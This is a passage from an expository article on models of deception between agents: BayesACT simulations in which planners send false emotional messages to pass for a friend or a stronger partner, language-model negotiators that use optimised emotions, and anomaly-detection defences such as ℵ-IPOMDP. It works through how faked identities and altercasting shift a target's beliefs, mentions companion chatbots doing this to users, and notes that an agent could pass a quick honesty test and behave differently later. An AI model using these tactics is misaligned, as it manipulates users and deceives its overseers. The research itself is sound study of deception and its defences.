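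The agent then compares its predictions with what it observes:

$$b(s')\propto \Pr(\omega_x\mid x')\,\Pr(\omega_f\mid f')\;\mathbb{E}_{b(s)}\!\left[\Pr(s'\mid s,b_a,a)\right]$$

The expectation averages the prediction over everything the agent thought possible beforehand. The factors in front of it raise the probability of states that fit the observed facts, $\omega_x$, and the observed emotional message, $\omega_f$. This update follows Bayes' rule, and the agent repeats it after every exchange.

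No simple formula solves this update, because the impression equations multiply ratings together and because a belief may have several peaks, such as "probably a friend, possibly a scrooge". Hoey and colleagues therefore use a particle filter, which represents the belief by a few hundred concrete guesses about the state:

1. Start with a set of guesses. With 300 of them, an agent that is 80% sure of a friend might begin with 240 friends and 60 scrooges.
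2. Act, and observe the reply.
3. Draw a new set from the old one in proportion to the guesses' weights, so that good guesses multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. Move each guess forward by drawing new sentiments from the rule above, computing the impressions and drawing the new facts of the task.
5. Weight each guess by how probable it makes the reply, and go back to the second step.

A few hundred guesses cover the space of possible identities only sparsely, so the filter can get stuck on whichever guess started nearest the truth. To prevent this, Hoey and colleagues add a little random noise to the unknown identities in each round.

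In the simulations, two agents that knew their own identities but not each other's usually worked out roughly who the other was within about 15 steps. They managed this even when noise distorted the messages enough to turn "apprehend" into "confide in", because errors average out over many messages. They failed when the noise was two and a half times as large. They were also slow to adjust to change. In one run, an agent's partner kept switching between two identities, and the agent's estimate lagged about 30 steps behind. A deceiver could exploit this lag by establishing a friendly identity and then acting differently while the listener still believes in it.

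These simulations are an easy test, since both parties follow the same equations. Hoey and colleagues also ran a pilot with a tutoring program. Ten people used a version that chose its emotional replies with BayesACT, and ten used one that chose them at random. People rated the BayesACT tutor as better at understanding their mood and less awkward, but not significantly more human. Random replies are a weak comparison, because the random tutor could pick "I wonder if you are just too stupid for this" at any moment. The pilot supports the modest claim that people notice when emotional replies do not fit the situation.

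### The two shared rules

The rule for sentiments also yields a prediction about behaviour. The agent takes the distribution over $f'$, keeps the behaviour part $f'_b$ and averages over everything else:

$$\pi^{\dagger}(f'_b)=\int_{f'_a,f'_c}\int_{s}\Pr(f'\mid f,\tau,x)\,b(s)$$

To compute the normative action bias, the agent considers each pair of identities that the two parties might have, finds the behaviour that would keep deflection low for that pair, and weights these behaviours by how likely each pair is. The result is the affective message others expect from the agent on its own turn, or the message the agent expects to receive on the other party's turn.

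Because both sides use the same rule, a listener can use it to infer the sender's identity from a message. Asghar and Hoey demonstrate this with a simplified version in which the expected message is the average of the two identities. Suppose the listener has a potency of 1 and the sender a potency of −1. An honest sender transmits 0. The listener doubles the message, subtracts its own potency of 1 and correctly arrives at −1. If the sender transmits 1.5 instead, the same calculation, done correctly, gives a potency of 2, and the listener mistakes a weak sender for a strong one.

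Asghar and Hoey remark that the exact form of the rule is somewhat arbitrary as long as everyone shares it. People learn theirs through long socialisation, so researchers have to measure it separately for each culture, and the differences can be large. *Affect Control Theories* (Kroska, Powell and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Jun Zhao which found that people who are nice to someone with a poor reputation are stigmatised in the United States but can improve their own standing in China. A warm message to a scrooge therefore conveys a different identity for its sender in each country.

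A sender can learn at least part of the rule without a survey. Kroska and colleagues also report that Austin van Loon and Jeremy Freese predicted ratings from patterns of word use, with correlations above 0.85 for evaluation, 0.80 for potency and 0.75 for activity. A program trained only on people's writing could therefore learn much of what people expect of a friend.

The social coordination bias, $\Pr(x'\mid f',\tau',x,a)$, predicts what the parties will do and how things will turn out in practical terms, given who they are and how the interaction feels. In the tutoring program, Hoey and colleagues assume that a student is less likely to gain skill when deflection is high, because she is busy coping with a tutor who is behaving oddly. In a game of cooperation, Asghar and Hoey assume that each player tends to choose the move closest in feeling to the affective message expected of that player.

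Asghar and Hoey compare the two rules to a loose contract between agents that have shown each other their types. The contract only guides the search for a good move, and nothing forces the agents to keep it. An agent that shows a false type gets the benefits of the contract without being the type it presupposes.

A person may have more than one genuine identity. In *Bayesian Affect Control Theory of Self*, Hoey and Schröder (2015) describe a fictional chief executive who is powerful and lively at the office and gentler with her family in the evening. A model that represents her self-concept as a probability distribution would have a peak for each identity, and a message that fits either one is honest. A change of manner between settings therefore doesn't prove that a sender is faking. Proof would require showing that the message fits none of the sender's identities.

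### One warm message from a scrooge

The following calculation illustrates how much a single false message can change a listener's belief about the sender. It is not a published result. It leaves out inertia and impressions and assumes that the listener considers only two possibilities, that the sender is a friend or a scrooge.

The listener sees itself as a friend. By Asghar and Hoey's figures, it expects another friend to send (1.98, 1.09, 0.96) and a scrooge to send (−0.26, −0.81, −0.77). The squared distance between the two messages is

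$$2.24^2+1.90^2+1.73^2=11.62$$

The listener starts out sceptical, with a belief of 0.20 that the sender is a friend. The sender is in fact a scrooge, but sends exactly what a friend would. If messages scatter around their expected values with variance $v$ on each scale, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{friend}\mid\text{message})=\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.80\,e^{-11.62/(2v)}}$$

With a noise variance of 1, the default in Hoey and colleagues' software, a false warm message raises the listener's belief in "friend" from 0.20 to about 0.99. An honest message would have lowered it to below 0.001. With a variance of 4, the level at which "apprehend" can come across as "confide in", the same false message raises the belief only to about 0.52. The deceiver can compensate for the noise by sending more warm messages. If the errors are independent, a second message raises the belief to 0.82 and a third to 0.95.

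The listener would have reached the same figures if the sender had been a real friend. With a variance of 1, the warm message is about 330 times as likely to come from a friend as from a scrooge. This ratio lets honest friends recognise each other quickly, and it is also why a scrooge gains by copying them. If there were no distance between friends' and scrooges' messages, neither an honest message nor a copied one would change the listener's belief about the sender. Adding noise to the messages hurts honest friends as much as it hurts the deceiver.

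A scrooge can deceive the listener even with an imperfect imitation. With a variance of 1, a scrooge who covers three quarters of the distance between its own expected message and a friend's still raises the listener's belief that it is a friend to 0.82. The listener's main weakness is that it considers only honest friends and honest scrooges, not a scrooge who is pretending, so it counts every warm message as evidence of friendship.

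### When only the target's own role matters

A player benefits from being taken for a friend only if it changes what the target does. We can trace this effect in the friend and scrooge game introduced earlier, where each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $10. The table below shows the message expected from the target, the behaviours closest to that message in feeling, and the chance that the target cooperates, which follows from the squared distances given earlier.

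| Target sees itself as | Target takes its partner for | Closest behaviours | Expected message (E, P, A) | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | treat, toast | 1.98, 1.09, 0.96 | over 99% |
| Friend | Scrooge | reform, lend money to | 0.46, 1.14, −0.27 | 90% |
| Scrooge | Friend | curry favour, look away from | −0.26, −0.81, −0.77 | 25% |
| Scrooge | Scrooge | borrow money, chastise | −0.91, −0.80, −0.01 | 15% |

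Everything in the table except the last column comes from Asghar and Hoey. In their game, a player picks a move at random, and the probability of a move falls exponentially with its distance from the expected message. The percentages are based on a weight of $e^{-d/4}$ for each move, where $d$ is the distance given for that move in the earlier table and 4 is the variance they chose. If the exponent included the factor of 1/2 found in an ordinary Gaussian, all four percentages would be closer to 50%, but their order would not change and none would cross 50%.

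The target is more likely to cooperate than defect if it sees itself as a friend, and more likely to defect if it sees itself as a scrooge, regardless of its partner's identity. The partner's identity changes these probabilities by only about ten percentage points.

A deceiver who faces a scrooge and passes for a friend therefore raises the chance of cooperation from 15% to 25%, which is worth about $1 per round. If the deceiver also gets the scrooge to see itself as a friend, the chance rises to over 99% and the gain to more than $8. Changing how the target sees itself would benefit the deceiver even if the target knew the deceiver was a scrooge, because a target who sees itself as a friend would still cooperate nine times out of ten.

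The same equations describe how an agent comes to see itself differently. How someone treats the agent changes the impression of it, and $\psi$ pulls the agent's sense of itself towards that impression while $\xi$ holds it back. The agent's role shifts easily if its inertia is weak or if its idea of itself already has two peaks. Asghar and Hoey's players start out seeing themselves as 80% friend and 20% scrooge, so a message only has to move weight from one peak to the other. This can happen by accident. In one run, a player began to think worse of itself after receiving a message that was cooperative but cooler than a friend would send.

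A role imposed by someone else may not last. Kroska and colleagues summarise an extension of affect control theory to the self, in which people look for identities close to their sense of who they really are. If circumstances or a dominant person force an ill-fitting identity on them, they feel inauthentic and later compensate by taking on an identity that differs from their sense of self in the opposite direction. On this view, a role close to how the target already likes to see herself is the safer choice for a deceiver. The companion chatbot's role for its user, "the strong one", would suit someone who has always been proud of coping.

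The numbers in the table depend on choices that Asghar and Hoey made by intuition. They used "collaborate with" for cooperation and "abandon" for defection, and they expect similar choices to give similar results. The identities friend and scrooge are also far apart. If a target had a less extreme identity and its expected message lay about halfway between the two moves, its partner's identity alone could decide which move it made. Faking an identity would then work without any change of role. The table shows that altercasting can succeed where faking an identity is not enough, but not how often real people are in that position.

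### What tone leaves open

The three scales describe how an identity feels, and many different identities feel alike. Joseph and Morgan (2021), in *Friend or Foe*, call BayesACT unreliable for predicting which label people will choose. They cite a published simulation in which two agents came to agree that one of them was a "conservative" and the other a "great grandmother". The pairing fits emotionally, but people who meet someone as a great grandmother expect a great-grandchild to be present. The theory's usual remedy is to restrict the labels to those that belong in the setting, such as teachers and students in a school, but this can also go wrong. A program that first looks for people who belong with doctors will wrongly answer "patient" when asked whether a doctor is more likely to punch a patient or a trespasser.

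Joseph and Morgan therefore combined sentiments with social traits, such as age and gender, and with associations between identities. They gave 78 people short written scenes and asked them to choose between two labels for a character, such as "bully" or "grandmother" for Ethel, who is attacking an enemy. The combined model predicted the share of people choosing each label with an average error of 10.9 percentage points, significantly better than sentiment or associations alone. They tested the original affect control theory rather than BayesACT, and used written scenes rather than tone of voice or style. But the weakness they describe affects any model that uses only the three scales.

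A revised BayesACT goes some way towards meeting the objection. Hoey and MacKinnon (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, give the agent explicit labels such as "doctor" and link each label to its usual sentiment through

$$G(x,y)\propto e^{-(y-M(x))^2/\gamma^2}$$

where $x$ is the label, $y$ the feeling the person evokes, $M(x)$ the label's average rating and $\gamma$ a measure of how loosely labels and feelings go together. In their example, someone sees a woman in a white coat in a hospital and, perhaps because of a stereotype, thinks it 70% likely that she is a nurse. Doctors rate higher than nurses on potency, at 2.95 against 1.9. The more power the woman displays, for instance by giving orders, the further the observer's belief shifts from nurse to doctor.

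The label and the feeling are then two sources of evidence, and the listener gives more weight to the more certain one. Hoey and MacKinnon expect people to rely on feelings when the facts are unclear. A user chatting with a stranger has few facts, so tone should strongly influence who the user thinks the stranger is. A notice that the stranger is a program adds a fact, but later messages may still feel like a friend's.

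In such a setting, the deceiver's tone can fit several identities, and the words help the listener choose among them. The companion chatbot's weariness and warmth could equally be those of a grieving neighbour, a homesick student or a fellow sufferer, and the listener infers which one from the sentence about its father.

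## Simulating an agent that fakes its identity

The scrooge in the earlier calculation already knew which false message to send. An agent acting on its own would have to find one. Asghar and Hoey gave BayesACT agents a planner that can do this, although the agents' reward is only what they win in a game, with nothing added for deception.

### How the planner searches

The planner uses Monte-Carlo tree search, which estimates how good an action is by playing out many possible futures. Asghar and Hoey call their version POMCP-C. It extends an existing algorithm, POMCP, to actions and observations that vary continuously, as tone does. Before each move, the agent repeats the first four of these steps until its time runs out:

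1. It draws a guess about the current situation, including who its partner is, from its belief state.
2. It draws a candidate message from the region around the message that others expect from it. It adds the candidate to the tree only if it differs enough from those already there.
3. When a candidate is new, the agent plays the game forward quickly with roughly chosen moves and records the total reward.
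4. When the tree already holds enough candidates, the agent picks one, simulates the partner's reply and continues from there.
5. When time is up, it takes the action with the highest average reward, observes the real reply and keeps only the part of the tree that matches it.

In the fourth step, the agent picks the candidate $j$ with the highest value of

$$V(hj)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(hj)}}$$

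Here $h$ is the history so far, $V(hj)$ is the candidate's average reward, $N(h)$ is the number of visits to this point in the tree, and $N(hj)$ is the number of times the agent has tried the candidate. The constant $c$ sets the size of a bonus for rarely tried candidates, so the agent tries a message again even if it did badly once.

Because the simulated replies come from BayesACT's own equations, the planner can predict what identity the partner will infer for the agent after each candidate message, and what the partner will do as a result. It chooses between honest and misleading messages purely by the reward they bring. A misleading message chosen this way also meets the behavioural test of intention from Ward, Toni and colleagues if the agent would not have sent it had the partner been certain to cooperate anyway.

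How far the agent strays from the expected message depends on its planning time, how widely it samples and how many candidates it keeps. According to Asghar and Hoey, an agent with few resources keeps to the norm because it has not found anything better, not because it has weighed profit against the discomfort of breaking the norm. Such an agent could pass a quick test of honesty and then behave differently when it has more time to plan.

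### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Asghar and Hoey first tried the planner on the friend and scrooge game. Two agents with equal planning time played 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The results depended on the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses for each round the agent waits for it.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agents cooperated throughout, according to the conference paper. The longer technical report mentions occasional defections once both agents had 60 seconds to plan, though these became somewhat rarer above 120 seconds. With a factor of 0.9, the agents cooperated only if they had less than about 10 seconds to plan. Given more time, one of them began to defect after a few rounds, and the longer it could plan, the earlier it defected. The other defected in response, and both ended up with less.

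The discount factor matters so much because of the payoffs. A player receives $10 whenever its partner cooperates, plus $1 whenever it defects itself. A single defection therefore earns $1 now but, in every later round, costs $10 times any drop in the partner's chance of cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.9, all later rounds together are worth 9 rounds today, so a defection pays if it permanently lowers that chance by less than 1.1 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth 99 rounds, and the limit is 0.1 points.

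A short-sighted agent thus only has to find a situation in which its partner seems unlikely to react much. Asghar and Hoey explain that with extra time, such an agent examines more short-term options and finds some where it can get away with defecting for a while. A far-sighted agent uses the extra time to search further ahead, and reaches the rounds in which the partner retaliates.

The short-sighted agent often misjudged its partner. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, it earned an average of $1.64 per round, compared with $7.33 for the far-sighted agent. It also seldom outsmarted a partner with only one second to plan, because even that partner adapted quickly. It usually earned slightly more than that partner but less than it would have through cooperation. Only a partner that always cooperated was easy to exploit. With more than 30 seconds of planning,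 the short-sighted agent usually started defecting against it by the second round.

Planning time had the same effect in a later simulation with a larger group. In *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, Jung and Hoey (2017) connected 169 BayesACT agents in networks, where each played its neighbours for 60 rounds. They describe an agent with more running time as more "scheming". On one network with the same payoffs, cooperation fell from 49.8% with no planning time to 45.9% with one second and 38.6% with ten seconds.

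These games measure defection, and an agent can defect without faking its identity. To observe a faked identity, Asghar and Hoey needed a game in which the players' identities determine who gets their way.

### The weaker robot that poses as the stronger

In that game, two robots start at the middle of a line with goals at +5 and −5. Each robot prefers a different goal. A robot can earn up to 100 points per step at its preferred goal and up to 30 at the other, but only while its partner is within one unit of it. The game resembles the textbook problem of a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

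Each robot has an identity on the three EPA scales, though evaluation here only indicates which goal it prefers. Potency and activity decide who leads, through a rule that both robots know:

$$\text{leader}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_1-p_2)-(a_1-a_2)}}$$

Here $p$ and $a$ are potency and activity, and the subscripts refer to the robot and its partner. If the formula's value is at least 0.5, the robot treats itself as the leader and heads for its own goal; otherwise it follows. Asghar and Hoey describe the leader as the robot that is more powerful or more active, but under the formula a large deficit on one scale can cancel an advantage on the other.

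The would-be deceiver has the identity (2, −1, −1), and its partner has (−2, 1, 1). If both are honest, the deceiver's leader score is 0.02, so it follows its partner to −5 and earns 30 points per step.

In the simpler version of the game, the robots use the averaging rule introduced earlier, so the expected message is the average of the two identities. Asghar and Hoey's conference poster shows what a faked message does to the choice of leader:

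| | Honest message | Faked message |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Identity the partner infers | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Deceiver's leader score, as the partner sees it | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Where both robots go | −5 | +5 |

The deceiver misrepresents only its potency and activity. It tells the truth about which goal it prefers, because a follower has to know where to go.

The two robots together earn up to 130 points per step wherever they meet, and the faked message shifts 70 of those points from the partner to the deceiver. The partner still does better than if it had refused to go anywhere.

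Asghar and Hoey count a game as a manipulation if the weaker robot leads its partner to believe that it is more powerful or more active, and the partner therefore ends up close to the weaker robot's preferred goal. When both robots had equal resources and two seconds of planning each, this happened in 80 of 1,000 games. It happened in 150 when the weaker robot started with a better estimate of its partner's identity. That robot spent less time working out the identity, but it still considered few messages other than the expected one.

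Asghar and Hoey then also widened the robot's search by raising the spread of its sampling from 0.5 to 2 and the number of candidates it could keep from three to six. The partner follows only if the message's potency and activity add up to more than 2. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that about 2% of sampled messages meet that condition with the narrow spread and about 16% with the wide one, if the spread is a variance and the robot knows its partner's identity.

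The wider search helped only once the robot also had time to use it. The table shows averages over ten sets of 100 games. The third column of figures gives the reward expected from the manipulation rate alone.

| Planning time | Manipulations per 100 games | Reward per game | Reward implied by the rate | Manipulations, full BayesACT | Reward, full BayesACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 7.3 | 425 | 702 | 8.9 | 416 |
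| 30 s | 31.5 | 1,002 | 1,041 | 26.4 | 765 |
| 60 s | 36.8 | 1,076 | 1,115 | 31.6 | 872 |
| 120 s | 38.6 | 1,149 | 1,140 | 34.6 | 934 |
| 360 s | 45.0 | 1,192 | 1,230 | 37.8 | 967 |
| 600 s | 47.5 | 1,222 | 1,265 | 41.2 | 1,014 |

With 600 seconds to plan, the weaker robot got its way in about 48% of games. Most of the improvement came in the first 30 seconds, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially as the robot looks further ahead. The code was unoptimised Python, so the absolute times are a poor guide to how long a modern system would need.

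The implied reward comes from a simple calculation. Each game lasts 40 steps, and the robots spend about 20 of them settling who leads, which leaves 20 steps for earning points. A robot that always got its way would therefore earn about 20 × 100, or 2,000. One that got its way in 48% of games and followed in the rest would earn

$$(0.48\times20\times100)+(0.52\times20\times30)=960+312=1{,}272$$

The actual 1,222 is 4% lower and is 61% of the ceiling. The calculation is about equally accurate for all planning times of 30 seconds or more, but it fails at 2 seconds, where the robot earned only 425, less than the 600 it would have earned by following its partner every time. The robot and its partner must often have met late or not at all. The rise from 425 to 1,222 therefore overstates what the robot gained by deception. The higher manipulation rate accounts for about 560 of the 797 extra points,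 and better coordination probably accounts for most of the rest.

The last two columns of the table come from a version that uses BayesACT's full impression equations instead of the simple average. The planner in this version tracks 18 numbers rather than 9, and it found fewer successful deceptions in the same time, but the trend was the same.

### Manipulation or altercasting?

Asghar and Hoey define both altercasting and manipulation, but in this game they count only manipulations. They do not report whether the followers also came to see themselves differently. This can't be inferred from a follower's movements, because the leader rule depends only on the difference between the follower's ratings of the two robots. A follower that still rates its own potency and activity at 1 but mistakenly rates its partner's at 2 gives the partner a leader score of 0.88. A follower that correctly rates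 its partner at −1 but has come to rate itself at −2 gives the partner the same score, so both followers go to +5.

In the simpler version, the message rule makes manipulation the more likely explanation. When a message is stronger than expected, the follower infers that the two identities add up to more than it thought, and it attributes the surplus to whichever identity it is less sure of. The follower starts out almost certain of its own identity and very unsure of its partner's, so it attributes nearly all of the surplus to the partner. Any surplus it attributed to itself would make it see itself as stronger, which would move it away from becoming a follower.

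With the full equations, a player's view of itself can fall, as it did in one prisoner's dilemma game in the technical report. An agent with 120 seconds to plan defected in the first round against a partner with one second, and then both cooperated for nine rounds. The partner still rated itself lower and lower on evaluation, from 2.04 after the first round to 0.81 after the fourth and −0.03 after the tenth. Asghar and Hoey attribute this to the partner taking some of the blame for the original defection. Its messages grew more negative, the agent came to think worse of itself too, and the agent defected in every round from the eleventh on. The partner's role changed, but this hardly counts as altercasting, since a partner that feels less like a friend is less useful to the agent.

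A separate test suggests that robots can also take on useful roles. Asghar and Hoey gave pairs of robots identities drawn at random from 500 in the Indiana lexicon. Without noise, robots that knew their own identity agreed on a goal in 91% of games, with an average reward of 1,403. Robots that started out unsure of their own identity agreed in 95%, with an average reward of 1,584. The unsure robots quickly took contrasting roles, one much less powerful than the other. Robots that knew their own identity spent the opening steps trying to sway each other, which went especially badly when they were about equally powerful.

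No agent in that test faked its identity, and the flexible robots benefited from their flexibility. But a robot that readily accepts the weaker role could also accept it when a deceiver imposes it. To test this, researchers could pair the planner with a robot that is uncertain about its own identity and compare the robot's estimate of that identity before and after the game. BayesACT already tracks this estimate, so the comparison would take little extra work.

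### Conduct outweighs the message

The technical report shows a limit to how much a false message can achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, Asghar and Hoey added random noise to the emotional messages, from almost none to so much that the messages carried hardly any information. Against a partner that always defected, or that cooperated twice and then always defected, the agent played much the same at every noise level, because the partner's moves were such strong evidence of its identity. Only messages with very little noise had a noticeable effect. They made the agent defect more against strategies like tit-for-tat, because the hostile messages that came with each defection did more damage.

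By this account, a scrooge that keeps taking the dollar would not pass for a friend for long, however warm its tone. The test weakens that conclusion because the partners with fixed strategies always sent a message that matched their move, so no partner defected while sending a warm message. The results with noise also show only that the agent can do without the messages when the moves carry the same information, not which it would rely on if they disagreed.

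The other weakness is the assumption that defecting feels like "abandon", which people rate as very bad. In a survey, people who had played the game rated defecting at only (−0.7, 0.9, 0.7), or mildly bad and fairly powerful, and cooperating at (1.4, 0.1, 0.2). Jung and Hoey used these ratings in some of their simulations. They attribute their other agents' stronger reactions to the larger gap between the two moves in the default ratings. If people see a defection as a smaller offence, it is also weaker evidence of who the other player is, and a friendly message might count for more.

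In the robot game, the deceiver's behaviour does not expose its false identity, because a leader is supposed to head for its own goal, which is what the deceiver is already trying to do. A false identity should therefore last longest when it calls for behaviour that already serves the deceiver. Users of a companion chatbot also have less behaviour to check its messages against, because it does little besides send messages.

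### Bargaining between language models

More recent simulations replace the mathematical agents with language models that bargain over prices. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searched for the sequence of emotions that saves a buyer the most money. The program generated random sequences from seven emotions, including anger, sadness and happiness, tested them in simulated negotiations, and then recombined and altered the most profitable ones. The chosen emotion went into the buyer's prompt, while the seller got no emotional instructions. Three models were tested in each role, and buyers using the evolved emotion sequences saved more than the other buyers in all nine pairings. In one set of tests, savings rose from 11.4% after one round of this process to 41.7% after five.

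The researchers also describe sellers that invented deadlines and lied about a product's condition or the demand for it. They attribute these tactics to the optimisation, but their set-up optimised only the buyer's emotions, so the sellers may have bargained that way from the start.

*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used two components. One learned from recorded negotiations which of 28 emotions to show at each point, and the other, a small language model, learned to put that emotion into words. Removing the explicit choice of emotion substantially lowered the agent's overall results, which suggests that the emotions helped it negotiate.

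Showing an emotion can backfire if the agent does not adapt it to the situation. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned each buyer and seller one fixed emotion. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations and happy buyers in 28.9%. Half of the negotiations allowed no valid deal because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so these rates understate how often buyers reached a deal when one was possible. Happy buyers also got smaller discounts than fearful ones, averaging 10.1% compared with 17.4%.

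These programs choose which emotion to display, but none is designed to pass for someone else. They show that a search for profitable emotional displays can work on language models too. This makes a similar search over identities plausible, but doesn't show how well it would work.

### Targets that suspect nothing

In all of these simulations, the target is a program, and BayesACT agents may be more patient than people. In studies that Jung and Hoey cite, people in networked games cooperate 55% to 70% of the time at first, but fall below 20% to 40% after about 20 rounds. When the BayesACT agents' cooperation declined, it typically fell by less than five points over a whole game. A deceiver that relies on continued goodwill would probably get less of it from people.

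Neither the follower in the robot game nor the listener in the earlier calculation accounts for the possibility that its partner is pretending. Asghar and Hoey remark that even devious agents have to follow the norms of the society they want to manipulate, or others will become suspicious. No partner in these games can become suspicious, so their planner stays near those norms only because it starts its search there. The model in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) gives the target a way to detect anomalies in the other agent's behaviour, so a message far from the expected one could do the deceiver more harm than good.

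## Modelling a listener who suspects deception

Unlike the listeners in BayesACT, those modelled by other researchers can become suspicious. Some work out what a deceiver would want them to believe. Others can't do that, but they notice when someone's behaviour doesn't fit any kind of partner they know.

### Types and depth of reasoning

Both approaches use the interactive POMDP, or IPOMDP, in which an agent is unsure about the other party as well as the state of the world. What it tries to infer is the other party's type. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, define a type as a persona, meaning what someone wants and can perceive, together with that person's beliefs. Those beliefs may be about the first agent's beliefs, which may be about the second agent's, and so on. Endless nesting would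 make the calculation intractable, as *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) explains, so modellers stop at a fixed depth $k$:

$$\text{what an agent of depth } k \text{ tracks}=(s,\ \theta_{k-1}),\qquad \theta_{k-1}=(\text{persona},\ b_{k-1})$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $\theta_{k-1}$ is the other party's type and $b_{k-1}$ is that party's beliefs. An agent of depth −1 only reacts to events. An agent of depth 0 infers the other party's goals from its actions. An agent of depth 1 knows that the other party is making such inferences and plans its own behaviour accordingly. An agent of depth 2 expects the other party to plan in this way.

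*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of waving to a friend in the street who does not wave back. You might conclude that the friend did not see you. If you reason further about the friend's thoughts, you might conclude that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, or even followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you.

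An agent cannot correctly model a partner who reasons more deeply than it does, because the partner's reasoning already includes a model of the agent's. A deceiver who reasons more deeply than its target can exploit this limit.

### Passing for a random partner

Alon, Barnby and colleagues demonstrate this with a 12-round game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver reasons at depth 0 and thinks the sender either makes offers at random or is selfish. A selfish sender starts near zero and raises its offer after a refusal, so the receiver refuses until the offers improve. A random sender would not respond to refusals, so the receiver accepts whatever it offers.

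A sender of depth 1 foresees all this and pretends to be random. It opens with an offer too generous for a selfish sender, waits for the receiver to conclude that it is random, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them. It does not correct its belief, because a random sender is as likely to make twelve low offers in a row as any other particular sequence. The deceptive senders kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected them to.

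The first step can require the sender to give up very little. In the paranoia study, selfish senders hardly ever depart from their best move. If offers come in steps of 0.1, then under the study's settings a selfish sender would open with 0.1 instead of nothing about once in 22,000 games, while a random sender would do so once in 11. A single offer of 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds that the sender is random rather than selfish by about 2,000.

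This is a faked identity, much as in BayesACT, but the sender conveys it through offers instead of tone. The target also makes a different mistake, giving up bargaining because it believes nothing it does will make a difference. A customer service bot that acts too simple to negotiate with would be using the same trick.

### Thinking one step further

One defence is to reason more deeply than the deceiver. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models a buyer who first walks to one of two fruits, an apple or an orange, while a seller watches. The seller then sets prices for a second purchase. If the buyer walks eight steps for the apple, a trusting seller infers that the apple is worth at least eight to the buyer and charges just under that. A buyer of depth 1 anticipates this, so it sometimes takes a nearby fruit it likes less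 to make the other one cheaper later.

A seller of depth 2 expects this bluff. When one fruit is so close that bluffing takes almost no effort, the seller ignores the buyer's choice and prices both fruits equally. It gives the choice more weight when the buyer had to walk further. This leaves a buyer of depth 3 few new ways to deceive the seller, but it also means that an honest buyer who prefers the nearby fruit can no longer show it by taking that fruit.

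Deeper reasoning takes much more computation. With $M$ possible models of the other party, an agent of depth $k$ has to solve $M^k$ decision problems, so ten models and a depth of three mean 1,000 problems. The shop study cites an estimate that people reason to a depth of 1.6 levels on average. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) stops at two levels, citing evidence that further levels bring little benefit. Even so, a person who relies on this defence has to reason at least one level more deeply than the machine.

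### An alarm that needs no explanation

Alon, Barnby and colleagues offer a defence for a listener that cannot out-think the deceiver. They compare it to an ant colony with a parasite disguised as an ant. The guards may accept its appearance, but they can still notice that it eats instead of working. Their model, the ℵ-IPOMDP or Aleph-IPOMDP, adds an alarm of this kind to an ordinary IPOMDP agent. In the money game, it works as follows:

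1. For each type it knows, the receiver simulates many ways in which the game could have gone so far.
2. It compresses the simulated sequences of offers and the real one with gzip, an ordinary file compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a supposedly random sender who offers 0.1 again and again gives itself away.
3. It compares its total earnings with the simulated totals. A total that is unusually low or unusually high fails the test.
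4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either test.
5. When no type is left, it stops acting on its beliefs and refuses every offer for the rest of the game.

The final step hurts the receiver too, but it works as a threat because the deeper sender can foresee it. In the simulations, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and be generous enough to keep the receiver's total within the expected range. With one pair of settings, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The alarm limits the deception without ending it, because the sender knows how the alarm works and can calculate how much it can deceive without triggering it. With some settings, the alarm also reduced the receiver's own earnings by more than half.

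A second game tests the alarm when one player's gain is the other's loss. One player picks a row and may know which of two payoff tables applies, while the other picks a column and has to infer the table from the first player's moves. A deceptive row player acts as if the other table applied. The column player then picks a column it wrongly thinks is safe and loses 4 points. On average, the row player finished about 7 points ahead.

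A column player of depth 2 recognises the bluff and wins 2 points per round from the bluffer, who does not understand why. If the bluffer has the alarm, it notices that its opponent's moves are unusual and switches to the row with the best worst-case result. In this game, that means playing honestly, and both players end up with zero. The players learn their scores only at the end, so the alarm cannot use the comparison of earnings and relies entirely on the pattern of moves.

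### What a false alarm costs

In the money game, the sender closest to an honest partner is one whose offers really are random. It offers half the money on average, so each party can expect about 6 units over 12 rounds if the receiver accepts everything. If a false alarm after the third round makes the receiver refuse the remaining nine offers, each loses about 4.5 units. The sender cannot win back the receiver's trust because it does not respond to refusals.

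False alarms are likely under strict settings. In the run with the 40% reduction, the receiver treated only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its simulations as normal. A truly random sender would therefore fail any single check about 60% of the time, and one failure rules out the random type for good. Such a sender can't choose its offers to stay inside the range, as a deceiver can. Alon, Barnby and colleagues found that no setting worked best against every sender, and they suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence.

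An overly suspicious listener can also lose money without any alarm going off. In the paranoia study, a receiver of depth 2 needed five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, compared with two for a receiver of depth 0, because it first had to rule out a sender pretending to be random. It did worse against a simple selfish sender, because it expected only sophisticated opponents and mistook the sender's low offers for random ones, accepting most of them. It refused too rarely to discover that the sender would have raised its offers after a refusal. A suspicious listener therefore needs to test its suspicion, for example by refusing an offer or asking a direct question.
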